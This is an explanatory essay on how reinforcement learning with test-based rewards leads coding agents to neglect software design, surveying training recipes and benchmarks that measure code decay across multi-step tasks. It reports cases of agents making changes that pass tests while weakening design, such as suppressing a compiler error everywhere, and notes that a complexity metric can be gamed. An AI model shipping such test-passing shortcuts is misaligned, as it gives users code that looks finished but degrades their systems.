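# Why coding models make short-sighted design choices, and how training could reward the design of whole systems

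## Software design and how coding models are trained

Software design means deciding how to divide a program into pieces and how much those pieces depend on one another. The design of a whole system is called its architecture. Design often has little effect on what a program does now but a large effect on how hard it is to change later. Much programming work now goes to coding agents, language models that read files, edit code and run commands over many steps to finish a task. Developers improve these agents with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the behaviour that earned more reward. The reward usually comes from automatic tests, which check what a program does.

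### One exporter, two designs

Take a small program that exports sales reports. At the moment it has to produce comma-separated text (CSV) and an HTML table for a web page. A programmer in a hurry might put both cases in one function:

```python
def export(report, fmt):
    rows = [[str(v) for v in row] for row in report.rows]
    if fmt == "csv":
        return "\n".join(",".join(r) for r in rows)
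    if fmt == "html":
        cells = ["".join(f"<td>{c}</td>" for c in r) for r in rows]
        return "<table>" + "".join(f"<tr>{c}</tr>" for c in cells) + "</table>"
```

A programmer who expects more formats might give each one its own module, meaning a separate piece of the program, here a file. Every module offers the same `render` function, and a short table maps names to modules:

```python
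EXPORTERS = {"csv": CsvExporter(), "html": HtmlExporter()}

def export(report, fmt):
    return EXPORTERS[fmt].render(report)
```

A test that exports a known report and compares the output with the expected text passes whether or not the exporter is a single function. The single-function version is shorter, and it is arguably the better program if nobody ever wants another format.

Then a customer asks for an Excel file in which numbers stay numbers, so that the accountants can add them up. The first line of the one-function exporter turns every value into text for every format. The programmer can change that line, which means reworking and rechecking CSV and HTML too, or can add a special case that reads from the raw report, which is quicker. With the modular exporter, the programmer adds one new file and one new entry in the table, without opening the CSV code. Coupling is the degree to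 which a change in one part of a program forces changes in others. The formats in the one-function exporter are tightly coupled because they share the line that turns values into text.

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, set out the classic remedy. His example was a small indexing program that rotates each line of a text so that every word comes first once, then prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. He divided it into modules in two ways. One version follows a flowchart, with a module for each processing step, and all the modules work directly on the same tables in memory. In the other, a single module holds the lines, and the rest of the program can access the characters only by calling that module's functions. He then considered five design decisions that might later be reversed. Changing the input format affects one module in both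 versions. But no longer keeping all the lines in memory, or no longer packing four characters into each machine word, means changing every module of the flowchart version and just one of the other.

He called the principle information hiding. Each module contains one design decision, and its interface (also called an API) is the set of functions through which other code uses the module. The interface should reveal as little of that decision as possible. He found that he had broken this rule in his own work. The interface of his rotation module specified the order of the results, which other modules didn't need, and this ruled out a version that produced the results already sorted.

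Parnas also noted that the two versions could produce identical machine code. In that case they differ only in the text that people read and edit, and no test of the program's behaviour can detect the difference. He reasoned about a program that a good programmer could write in a week or two, and he did not measure maintenance costs. Still, his reasoning is easy to check by hand, and the exporter supports it on a smaller scale.

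More modules do not always make a better design. In their written debate *aposd-vs-clean-code*, Ousterhout and Martin (2025), who have each written a book on programming, disagree about how short a function should be but agree that a programmer can split code too far. For Ousterhout, the sign of this is a pair of functions that nobody can understand without reading both. They discuss a prime-number generator that Martin had split into eight tiny methods. When Martin returned to it eighteen years later, he struggled with its names and structure, and he then had as much trouble with Ousterhout's rewrite. This suggests that counting modules, or asking one expert, may be an unreliable way to grade design.

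### Debt, and tactical programming

Technical debt is the usual term for the extra work that a quick change, made for an immediate need, adds to later changes. It comes from *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), a short report on building financial software. Cunningham defended taking on a little debt. First-time code may work fine and satisfy the customer, and a little debt speeds up development if the code is soon rewritten. The debt becomes a problem when the code is never rewritten: "Every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest on that debt." In the exporter, the interest is the time each later programmer spends working around the line that turns everything into text.

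Ousterhout (2018), in *Can Great Programmers Be Taught?*, contrasts tactical programming, which leads to more of this debt, with strategic programming, which leads to less. Tactical programming aims to get the next feature or bug fix working as soon as possible and accepts a few shortcuts. Strategic programming aims for a design that makes later work simpler, which in his estimate takes 10 to 20 percent more time now. He advises programmers who change existing code to leave the system looking as though it had been designed for the change from the start, rather than modify as few lines as possible. By that standard, whoever gets the Excel request should first move the text conversion out of the shared line, even though the customer didn't ask for that. His book, *A Philosophy of Software Design, 1st Edition*, warns against putting such work off until the current crunch is over, since another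 crunch usually follows.

In SE Radio's interview *John Ousterhout on A Philosophy of Software Design* (2022), Ousterhout argued that complexity builds up from shortcuts that are each too small to matter, with every programmer on a project taking dozens a week. He believes that good design saves far more time than it takes, but he conceded that nobody had managed to run an experiment to prove it. A manager can measure a 5 percent slip in this week's deadline but not how much faster coding will be two years later.

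Training by reward has the same difficulty, because a reward must be a number that can be computed. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than fifty papers on RL for software and finds that most methods reward only part of what makes code good. A program can behave correctly and still be hard to understand, and the two qualities are hard to combine into one score. Some users think they can see the result. *Are Coding Agents Great Programmers?* (jiahanxie353, 2026) calls the agents tactical programmers. That is one daily user's impression, but researchers have also begun to measure how designs get worse as agents work on them.

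### The single-task training loop

The standard way to train a coding agent by RL starts from the history of real software projects. Suppose the exporter is one of these projects and its developers added the Excel format last March.

The people who build the training task restore the code to the commit, or saved version, just before that change. They pack it into a container, a sealed copy of the software and everything it needs to run, which any machine can start afresh. They add a task description, often the text of the issue in which somebody requested the feature, and two kinds of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the Excel export works. Pass-to-pass tests pass before the change and must still pass after it, so they catch regressions, meaning behaviour that the change broke. The tests that decide the agent's grade are called hidden tests because the agent typically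 never sees them. The task, the software and the grader together make up an environment.

Builders can check an environment by running the tests on the developers' own solution. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a version of this check in current use, in which the tests must fail before the developers' change and pass after it, and the builders reject any environment where the change causes a regression. For Beam, AI agents do much of the construction. They also write down what the task description requires before they look at the hidden tests, presumably to catch tests for requirements the description left out.

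*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes the rest of the loop. The agent reads the issue, then runs a command or makes an edit, reads the output and decides what to do next, often for dozens of steps. When it decides the work is finished, it calls a `submit` command. The record of one such run is called a rollout. The grader then runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if the final code passes them and 0 if it does not, with no reward for any earlier step.

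A single 0 or 1 tells the trainers very little, so the model attempts the same task ten times and the method compares the attempts with each other. Each rollout $i$ gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R + \delta}$$

where $R_i$ is its reward, $\bar{R}$ the average over the ten, $\sigma_R$ their standard deviation and $\delta$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Say three of the ten pass. The average is 0.3 and the standard deviation about 0.46, so each passing rollout gets roughly +1.5 and each failing one roughly −0.65. Training then makes everything the model wrote in the three passing rollouts more likely and everything in the seven failures less likely. If all ten pass, or all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the trainers drop the group. This comparison within a group is the core of a method named GRPO (group relative policy optimization), and Golubev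 and colleagues use a close variant.

Suppose two of the three passing rollouts added Excel as a special case, while the third reorganised the exporter into modules. All three get +1.5, because the formula has no term for how the code is designed.

Two details of their setup also bear on design. They filtered 21,336 available tasks down to 7,249, partly by excluding any whose solution modified more than seven files or reached 500 lines, so the model never trained on large reorganisations. They also penalised long rollouts. The penalty grew with each step past a threshold and reached a full point at the maximum length, so a correct solution that used every permitted step earned no more than a short failure. The recipe worked well for training the model to fix issues. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues that people have checked, its score rose from 11 percent to 20 percent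 after a warm-up on its own successful runs, and to 39 percent after RL.

### SWE-RL and DeepSWE

Early in 2025 it was not obvious that tests would supply the reward, because running them for thousands of projects is slow and many old projects no longer run. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) avoided running tests by comparing text. Its model, built on Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, received an issue with the full text of the relevant files and wrote all its edits in one go. An answer in the wrong format earned −1. Any other answer earned between 0 and 1, depending on how closely it resembled the patch that the project's developers had merged, as measured by a standard Python text-comparison routine. Training again compared rewards within a group, here 16 attempts at the same problem. The model reached 41.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified.

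This reward can, in principle, distinguish between the two exporters. If the developers had moved to separate modules, an answer that did the same would tend to score higher than one that added a special case. But the reward measures resemblance to the developers' code, so an equally good design with different names and a different file layout scores lower, and where the developers took a shortcut, an answer that copies it scores highest.

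*DeepSWE* (July 2025), a joint project of Together AI and the Agentica team, based its reward on tests alone. It trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, for six days on about 4,500 tasks, with eight rollouts per task. The reward was 1 if the agent's code passed a selected sample of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. Over 200 training steps, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23 to 42 percent. The training update excluded rollouts that ran out of time, steps or context, because an agent could otherwise find a correct fix early, go on to patch random files, and have all of those actions reinforced.

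From selected examples, Together AI also reports that the agent picked up habits nobody had rewarded directly, such as thinking through edge cases and running the project's existing tests before submitting. That is plausible, since one regression costs the entire reward and checking for regressions therefore pays. How the code is divided into modules has no such bearing on the result. (The scores are 2025 figures for fairly small open models, and no guide to what agents can do now.)

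### What has followed

Tests have become the main reward for training coding models. Masud and colleagues recommend them as the main reward for fixing issues wherever a project has them, with text similarity as a supplement at most. *CodeLift* (October 2026) calls the pass-all-tests reward "a standard recipe". Companies that sell the strongest agents publish less about their training, so this best describes the open literature.

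The supply of training tasks has grown greatly. *SWE-MILE* (2026) traces this growth from SWE-Gym, which turned real GitHub issues into training environments, to SWE-smith, which produces tens of thousands of tasks by planting artificial bugs in real code. SWE-Universe, a 2026 project cited by *LEGO-RL* (2026), aims for millions. In DeNovoSWE, a model generates a complete repository from a written specification, which is a much bigger task with more room for design decisions, but it is still a single task.

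Other work tries to get more information out of each attempt. *CodeLift* gives partial credit, weighted towards the tests that few attempts pass, because a plain pass rate can come mostly from trivial tests that the old code already passed. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) restores the repository to an earlier point in a run, branches off there, and uses the comparison to score an individual step. With training time held equal, this added 5.0 points on SWE-bench Verified over ordinary GRPO. Both methods assess more precisely how an agent solved the current task.

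*FC-SWE* (2026), also from October, comes closest to letting one attempt affect another. When a patch fails, the agent tries again with the failed patch and the test feedback in front of it, but training first resets the repository to its original state. The paper defines an attempt as a run that starts from the code as it stood for that issue and ends once the verifier has graded the patch. RL researchers call a complete attempt, from the starting code to the last reward, an episode, and nothing that happens after it can affect training. In the exporter example, the agent adds Excel by one route or the other, the tests pass, the agent gets its reward, and the modified code is discarded. If another task from the same project asks for a PDF format, the agent starts from the code that the human developers had at that point, so it never has to add PDF to an exporter it wrote itself.

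## Measuring how design decays when an agent extends its own code

To measure the problems a design choice causes later, researchers have to keep the code that the training loop discards. They give an agent a first task, then a second task that starts from the code it wrote for the first, and so on.

The task descriptions should also specify only external behaviour, such as the commands a program accepts and the output it prints, because listing the modules to write would give the agent a finished design. The tests should stay hidden too, because an agent that can read a test importing `CsvExporter` knows it is expected to write a separate class for CSV.

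Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, built a benchmark, or fixed set of tasks for comparing models, that meets all these conditions.

### Thirty-six growing programs

The benchmark has 36 programming problems, among them a backup scheduler, a password manager and a spreadsheet grader. Each has three to eight steps, called checkpoints, for a total of 196. The researchers wrote the problems by hand and dropped any that a strong agent could solve in one go or that didn't really test design decisions.

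The agent starts the first checkpoint with an empty directory. At each later checkpoint, it gets a new specification and the directory as it left it, in a fresh container with no record of the earlier conversation. It can't remember why it built something a certain way, so the code has to make that clear.

One of the problems is a command-line tool for searching source code:

1. Search Python files for an exact text or a regular expression, and print the position of every match.
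2. Do the same for JavaScript and C++.
3. Search by structure, so that a pattern with a placeholder such as `$X` matches any piece of code in that position.
4. Add rules that select particular kinds of code, and fix matches automatically.
5. Support Go, Rust and Java.

A loop that goes through Python files and compares text is enough for checkpoint 1. But an agent that writes Python-specific logic into that loop has to rework it at checkpoints 2 and 5, and checkpoint 3 requires the program to parse code rather than treat it as text. An agent that began with a separate parser for each language would have much less to change.

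The hidden tests run the finished program from outside and compare its output with the expected output. Core tests cover behaviour that the specification mentions or shows, while others cover error handling and less obvious cases. From the second checkpoint on, all the tests from earlier checkpoints run again to catch regressions. A checkpoint counts as strictly solved only if every test passes. Because one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail, the researchers also report an isolated rate, which leaves out the earlier tests, and a core rate, which requires only the core tests.

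### Erosion and verbosity

None of these tests can detect a badly organised program that works, so Orlanski and colleagues also measure the code itself. Their first measure starts from cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly its number of decision points plus one. They combine it with length to give every function $f$ a complexity mass:

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{SLOC(f)}$$

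Here $CC$ is the cyclomatic complexity and $SLOC$ the number of lines of source code. The square root keeps length from outweighing complexity. Structural erosion is the share of the total mass in functions whose complexity is above 10:

$$\text{erosion} = \frac{\sum_{f:\,CC(f)>10} \text{mass}(f)}{\sum_{f} \text{mass}(f)}$$

Suppose the search tool has one matching function with 100 lines and a complexity of 16, and four helper functions with 25 lines and a complexity of 4 each. The large function has a mass of 16 × √100 = 160, and the helpers have 4 × √25 = 20 each, or 80 together. Erosion is 160 / 240, or about 0.67. Splitting the large function into three, each with 36 lines and a complexity of 6, would leave no function with a complexity above 10. Erosion would drop to zero even if the split didn't make the program easier to understand, so an agent that knew the formula could exploit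 it.

Erosion also misses some bad designs. The one-function exporter scores zero because its complexity stays under the cut-off, even though its formats are tightly coupled. The measure does detect when an agent keeps adding branches to a function that already has too many.

The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are wasteful or copied:

$$\text{verbosity} = \frac{|\text{flagged lines} \cup \text{cloned lines}|}{\text{all lines}}$$

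A set of 137 rules flags wasteful patterns, such as a list comprehension that rebuilds a list without changing it. A line is cloned if it has the same structure as other lines in the program, and a line that is both flagged and cloned counts once.

Erosion barely correlates with whether the next checkpoint's tests pass, and *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) concludes that complexity and verbosity miss much of what makes agents' code harder to maintain.

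### What happened over the checkpoints

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models from late 2025 and the first half of 2026, telling each one only to solve the specification and keep track of its dependencies. No model solved any of the 36 problems from beginning to end. GPT-5.5 did best, with 14.8 percent of checkpoints strictly solved, which is 29 of the 196. Its isolated rate was 28.1 percent and its core rate 66.8 percent. So it usually got the main behaviour right and then failed on a less obvious case or on something it had broken earlier. (The highest core rate, 67.3 percent, belongs to Claude Opus 4.6 in the table of results, although the text credits Opus 4.5.)

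Results got worse as the programs grew. Across the models, the core rate fell from 64.6 percent at the first checkpoint to 35.5 percent at the last, while the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. Decaying code is one possible reason, and another is that later checkpoints may be harder. These figures can't separate the two because no agent in the experiment started a late checkpoint from clean code.

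The measurements of the code are more direct evidence of decay. Erosion rose in 77 percent of runs through a problem, and verbosity rose in 75.5 percent. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Some of that increase is natural in a growing program, but erosion is the complex functions' share of the total, so it rises only if they grow faster than the rest.

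Opus 4.7's work on a command-line resource manager called `forge` shows how this happens. Over eight checkpoints, the program's `main` function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92, increasing at every checkpoint. The first version used Python's standard library to read the command-line options. By the last checkpoint, the agent had replaced that with its own loop, which had two branches for each of seven options, such as one for `--role X` and one for `--role=X`. The branches followed the same template for every option, but the agent never moved them into a shared helper.

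Verbosity increased mostly through this kind of copying. Duplication grew by 96 percent over the checkpoints, while the density of lines that the rules flagged barely changed.

### Comparison with human projects

Human programmers' code can decay too, so for comparison Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects, ranging from hobby projects to major frameworks. Erosion averaged 0.34 in the latest versions of these projects and 0.68 in the agents' code. Verbosity averaged 0.19 in the projects and 0.44 in the agents' code. Average erosion was between 0.32 and 0.37 at every level of project popularity, so the gap doesn't come from comparing agents only with the most carefully maintained software.

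High verbosity isn't always a sign of carelessness. Hugging Face's `transformers` library scores 0.451, slightly above the agents' average, because each model family has its own file and the files repeat one another. That may be a reasonable choice for a library whose users often want to read or change one model at a time.

The researchers also sampled up to 30 commits from each project's history to see how the human code changed over time. Erosion rose in 53 percent of the projects for which they could compare the first and last samples, and in 77 percent of the agents' runs. Verbosity rose in 68 percent of the projects and 75.5 percent of the runs. The agents' code differs mainly in how fast it becomes more verbose.

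It is hard to say how much faster the agents' code decays than human code. According to the paper, the agents' erosion grew by 0.0264 per checkpoint and their verbosity by 0.0144, roughly five and seven times the human rates of 0.0053 and 0.0022. But the human figures are medians, while the agents' figures appear to be averages, which a few very bad runs can pull upwards. An agent's step is also one new set of requirements, whereas two sampled commits in a human project may be days or years apart. And the human projects are different programs from the 36 in the benchmark. The finding that the agents' code has about twice the erosion and verbosity of human code is therefore better supported than the estimates of how much faster they grow.

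Some of the human code may come from AI tools. In the 321 projects with enough commits on both sides of January 2024, erosion rose by a median of 0.014 after that date, about half of what an agent added in a single checkpoint.

### Asking for better code

The simplest remedy would be to ask the agent for better design. Orlanski and colleagues repeated the experiment on three OpenAI models with two longer prompts. In the first, "anti-slop", they told the agent to group related functions into files and to avoid very large functions, long if/else ladders, needless checks and trivial wrappers. In the second, "plan-first", they told it to plan, write a simple solution, make sure it is correct and then refactor, which means improving the structure of code without changing what it does. Each cell in the table gives the results for the plain prompt, anti-slop and plan-first, in that order.

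| Model | Strictly solved (%) | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2 / 11.2 / 8.2 | 0.64 / 0.42 / 0.55 | 0.46 / 0.31 / 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7 / 9.2 / 9.7 | 0.51 / 0.28 / 0.39 | 0.33 / 0.24 / 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8 / 9.2 / 8.2 | 0.49 / 0.21 / 0.29 | 0.32 / 0.21 / 0.25 |

The prompts improved the code by up to a third, according to the paper's abstract, but in the table the anti-slop prompt cuts GPT-5.5's erosion by more than half. That brings it to 0.21, well below the human average of 0.34. These models can evidently write less eroded code than they do by default.

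The improvement appeared at the first checkpoint, and after that the code mostly kept decaying at about the same rate, roughly 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt finished with better code than it started with. The wording of that prompt may partly explain the continued decay. From the second checkpoint on, it includes the instruction to "focus only on adding in the new features/changes", which is close to the opposite of the strategic programming that Ousterhout recommends. The wording can't be the whole explanation, though, because the plan-first prompt calls for refactoring at every checkpoint and didn't stop the decay either.

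Both prompts also reduced correctness. The strict rate fell by an average of 2.4 points with anti-slop and 3.6 with plan-first, and checkpoints cost about 12 percent more. Most of the loss came from GPT-5.5, which went from 29 solved checkpoints to 18 with anti-slop and 16 with plan-first. The results for the other two models changed by at most six checkpoints, and some of those changes may be due to chance because the table has only one run for each model and prompt.

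Measuring an agent's code while it works may help more than giving it advice beforehand. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (November 2026) describes agents that receive complexity scores for their code as they work on it. They reworked most of the functions identified in the feedback, and erosion fell without any harm to correctness. Since these agents could see the measure they were later scored on, their lower erosion is weaker evidence of good design than the same score from an agent that had never seen the measure.

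### Newer models

The models in the original experiment are several generations old, but Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard includes later ones. These are some of its results as of 21 November 2026, with GPT-5.5 for comparison. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons as it works.

| Model | Effort | Strictly solved (%) | Core (%) | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
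| GPT-6 Astra | extra high | 16.3 | 69.4 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | medium | 14.8 | 66.3 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Sol | medium | 15.3 | 67.9 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | extra high | 12.8 | 71.9 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium | 14.3 | 74.0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | extra high | 13.3 | 72.4 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | high | 14.8 | 66.8 | 0.49 | 0.32 |

The best strict rate has risen by three checkpoints, from 29 to 32, which is surprisingly little given how far coding agents advanced on other tasks in 2026. Verbosity has improved more, and GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort is now below the human average of 0.19. Erosion shows no clear trend. It ranges from 0.47 to 0.79 among the newer models, still above the human average of 0.34. For both Astra and Opus 5.5, erosion is much lower at the higher effort setting.

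The leaderboard doesn't show which prompt each run used, and some of its older rows match the anti-slop and plan-first runs from the paper. A lower erosion score for a newer model could therefore come from its prompt. The leaderboard also has no row for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Anyone who wants to test those models can use Harbor, a framework for running agents, which offers all 36 problems as ready-made multi-step tasks. Results so far cover only Python, although the specifications would work for any language.

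### SWE-Milestone: the same work with and without the agent's own history

To find out how much an agent's earlier work holds it back, researchers need to give it the same task twice, once on top of its own code and once on top of the human developers' code. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, did this with real projects. (Their benchmark was first called EvoClaw, and some papers still cite it under that name.)

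Deng and colleagues took seven open-source projects in five programming languages, including the machine-learning library scikit-learn and the command shell Nushell, and chose a period between two releases of each. AI agents then grouped the commits from that period into milestones, each with a single purpose. One milestone in the Go framework go-zero, for example, moves the project to a new version of its database client. They preferred milestones to single commits, which the SWE-CI benchmark uses, because many commits are trivial. The average milestone changes 570 lines in 27 files, and they estimate that most would take a human developer one to three days.

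The 98 milestones have 109 dependencies between them. If milestone C needs the functions that A and B introduce, the agent receives C only after submitting A and B. The agent works in one continuous session on one copy of the project, and it can't revise a milestone after submitting it. At each submission, the benchmark copies the code and runs the tests on the copy. In the isolated version, the agent gets each milestone separately and starts from the code that the human developers had at that point.

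The scoring separates new work from damage to old work. Recall is the share of a milestone's required new tests that the agent gets to pass:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{N_{\text{fixed}}}{N_{\text{required}}}$$

Precision compares the tests the agent fixed with the tests it broke, meaning those that passed before the milestone and should still pass:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{N_{\text{fixed}} + 1}{N_{\text{fixed}} + N_{\text{broken}} + 1}$$

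The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low whenever either is low. Suppose a milestone has two new tests and the agent passes both, but a careless edit breaks 20 old ones. Recall is 1, precision is 3/23 or 0.13, and the score is only 0.23. This can easily happen because the average milestone has about 17 new tests and more than 6,000 old ones. Two of the projects average fewer than two new tests per milestone, so a single bug in shared code can remove most of the score there.

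The models scored above 80 percent on isolated milestones, but the best result in the continuous version was 38.03 percent, from Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenHands, an open-source agent framework. The drop was largest on scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2 to 21.1 percent. Gemini 3 Pro fully completed 13.37 percent of milestones, the highest rate, where full completion means that every new and old test passes. Most of the milestones that agents completed came early and depended on little else. All 12 models date from early 2026 or before.

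The isolated score is high partly by design. While preparing the task descriptions, human annotators had a strong agent attempt each milestone separately and added missing details until strong models typically scored 80 to 90 percent. This doesn't undermine the comparison, since both versions use the same descriptions. But while the 80 percent score shows that the tasks are solvable, it is weak evidence of how well agents handle the vaguer requests that real developers write.

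The continuous score also counts some mistakes many times. A test that breaks at the second milestone keeps failing at later ones until the agent fixes the bug, so one early bug can lower several scores. Deng and colleagues traced these chains of failures for Opus 4.6 and found that inherited failures made up a growing share of the total as work went on. Meanwhile, the models' recall kept growing almost steadily while their precision levelled off, which means the agents could still add features late in a project but couldn't keep the old behaviour intact.

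Most of this seems to come from ordinary bugs. Deng and colleagues had another model compare the agent's code with the developers' and classify the original cause of each chain. The model attributed about 57 percent of the failures to code that was in the right place but had faulty logic. Agents that read and searched the code more tended to score better than others in the same framework, and the worst results came from agents that repeatedly edited the same files without running tests.

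So SWE-Milestone mainly measures how errors accumulate, and provides less evidence about design than SlopCodeBench does. Its agents also start from a mature project whose architecture people have already designed. Orlanski and colleagues object to benchmarks of this kind because the agent never faces the consequences of its own early decisions. But most professional programming is work on existing systems, and only SWE-Milestone includes isolated runs for comparison.

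*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark from November, tested newer models on long sequences of steps. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8 percent of individual steps but completed only 18.5 percent of its attempts at whole tasks, the best result of any model tested. This gap could arise without any decay, since an agent that passed each step with a probability of 0.568, independently of the others, would finish about 10 percent of four-step tasks. Differences between kinds of task are more informative. All the models together completed 2.9 percent of attempts when they had to build a system and then change its behaviour release by release, compared with 15.0 percent for optimization tasks. The release-by-release tasks may also be harder for other reasons.

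### Changes that pass the tests and weaken the design

Deng and colleagues also read some of the agents' changes and describe a few in detail, including two from Nushell. In the first, the task was to make the compiler report an error when `break` or `continue` appears outside a loop. The developers added a check and made an exception for the one place where it wrongly reported an error. The agent suppressed the error in every block of code and deleted the function that tells the compiler whether it is inside a loop. The tests still passed because a fallback elsewhere happened to catch the error.

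The second concerns an API. Nushell's type checker reports a mismatch as an error object with a field for the type it expected. The developers kept that field as a structured value so that other code can check it and respond to particular types. The agent's algorithm grouped the types in a way that no longer fit the field, so the agent turned the field into plain text. The agent also left in place 35 lines of duplicated logic that the developers had replaced with a shared function. The agent changed two files and the developers changed seven, and both versions passed all the new tests.

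Deng and colleagues expect such changes to make later milestones harder. This is plausible, but a few selected cases can't establish it. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) attributes most of the problems that remain after agents' changes to tests that were already failing.

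## Testing whether agent-written code makes later work harder

Short-sighted design matters for training only if it makes later work harder. SWE-Milestone came close to measuring this effect, but in its continuous version the agent did all the work in one session, so the length of the conversation may also have hurt its performance.

A stricter paired experiment changes only the starting code. The same agent does a later task, such as adding PDF to the exporter, once starting from human developers' code and once from an agent's. The task and the hidden tests are the same both times.

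Pairs in which both runs succeed or both fail show no difference. The result depends on the pairs in which only one run succeeds:

$$\Delta = \frac{n_{\text{agent code only}} - n_{\text{human code only}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, and a negative $\Delta$ means agents do worse on agent-written code. Agents rarely do exactly the same thing twice, so some pairs split in each direction by chance, and only an excess of splits in one direction is evidence of a difference.

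### CodeThread

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (June 2026), Patel, Hou and colleagues present CodeThread, a method for turning ordinary benchmark tasks into such pairs:

1. They take a project as it stood before the developers resolved an issue and delete the bodies of the functions concerned, leaving only their names and parameters.
2. A language model describes what is missing, and an agent writes the functions again.
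3. They keep the agent's version only if it passes every test that the original code passed and still fails the tests for the issue. This removes versions that broke something and versions that happened to resolve the issue early.
4. An agent then works on the original issue, once with the developers' functions in place and once with the agent's. It succeeds if the new tests and the old ones all pass.

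They drew 1,377 suitable tasks from four benchmarks, covering 78 projects and ten languages, and tested four models from 2025 and early 2026. Their main comparison uses the 406 tasks for which every model's rewritten functions remained after step 3. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost by starting from agent code.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
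|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Twelve of the sixteen results are losses, but several mean little. Each FeatBench task is worth 6.25 points, so Claude's gain there comes from one task and GPT-5's large loss from two. Every difference on SWE-bench Multilingual also amounts to one task. Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Pro, where the developers' solutions change about five files on average. Three models lost 7 to 13 points there, and GPT-5 lost nothing.

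The average loss, weighted by the number of tasks, was about 5.5 points. It was 4.05 points for bug fixes, 6.25 for new features and 8.21 for refactoring, although GPT-5 was again an exception and did slightly better at refactoring on agent code. There are only 70 refactoring tasks, so the ranking of the three task types is less certain than the overall loss.

Across all their runs, Patel and colleagues found 454 pairs in which only one run succeeded. In 64 percent of those pairs, the run on human code succeeded. If the author of the code made no difference, the split should be close to even.

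To find out what separates the two groups, they fitted a logistic regression (a statistical model) to the 405 pairs with complete data. For the functions written in the first step, they compared the agent's version with the developers' on cyclomatic complexity, nesting, length and a measure of verbosity. None of these differences helped predict which run would succeed.

Differences in input validation and error handling did help predict which run succeeded. For example, a developer's function might raise an error when an attribute is missing, while the agent's version fills in `None` and continues. Where the functions differed in this way, the odds that the run on human code was the one that succeeded were 1.83 times as high. Those odds were also higher when the agent wrote a longer change on agent code than on human code, though the extra length may be a result of difficulty rather than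 its cause. The full statistical model explains only a small part of the variation.

A language model acting as judge then examined 262 of the failures on agent code. The altered behaviour was still present after the second step in 86 percent of them, but the judge could connect it to the failing test in only 21 percent. About three quarters of the failures remain unexplained.

These results are better evidence of small, unnoticed changes in behaviour than of design quality. The agent didn't choose the functions, their parameters or the files they belonged in, and its instructions included step-by-step implementation notes, so it had almost no architectural decisions to make. The developers also wrote the later tests with their own code in mind. If an agent's function raised a different kind of error, it could fail such a test even if it was no harder to extend.

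### SWE-Maintain

CodeThread discards an agent's first attempt if it breaks existing tests. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (October 2026), Pan, Zhang and colleagues keep such attempts and let the agent continue from them. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three tasks each, reconstructed from the histories of 50 Python projects. For 192 of the 300 tasks, the hidden tests are the developers' own. The researchers wrote the tests for the other 108 from the task descriptions, without consulting the developers' solutions.

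A sequence like this can be unfair to the agent, since a later change in a real project sometimes contradicts an earlier one. Pan and colleagues therefore certified each sequence in three ways. They discarded tasks whose tests gave inconsistent results or whose descriptions revealed the solution. They ran the usual fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass checks on the developers' change for each task. Finally, they applied the developers' three changes in order and ran the accumulated tests after each one. If $S_i$ is the code after change $i$ and $T_i$ the tests for that change, then

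$$S_i \text{ must pass } T_1 \cup \dots \cup T_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, 2, 3.$$

In six sequences, the developers had deliberately changed earlier behaviour by the third task, so the researchers retired the outdated tests. If an agent's code fails an earlier test in a certified sequence, the developers' own changes can't be the reason.

The study tested five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. An agent attempted the second and third tasks in each sequence twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of the agent's own, always in a fresh session. This gave 1,996 pairs of attempts. Both runs of the first task started from identical code, so any difference there would be due to chance. On that task, the runs that would go on to build on the agent's own work scored 1.8 points higher.

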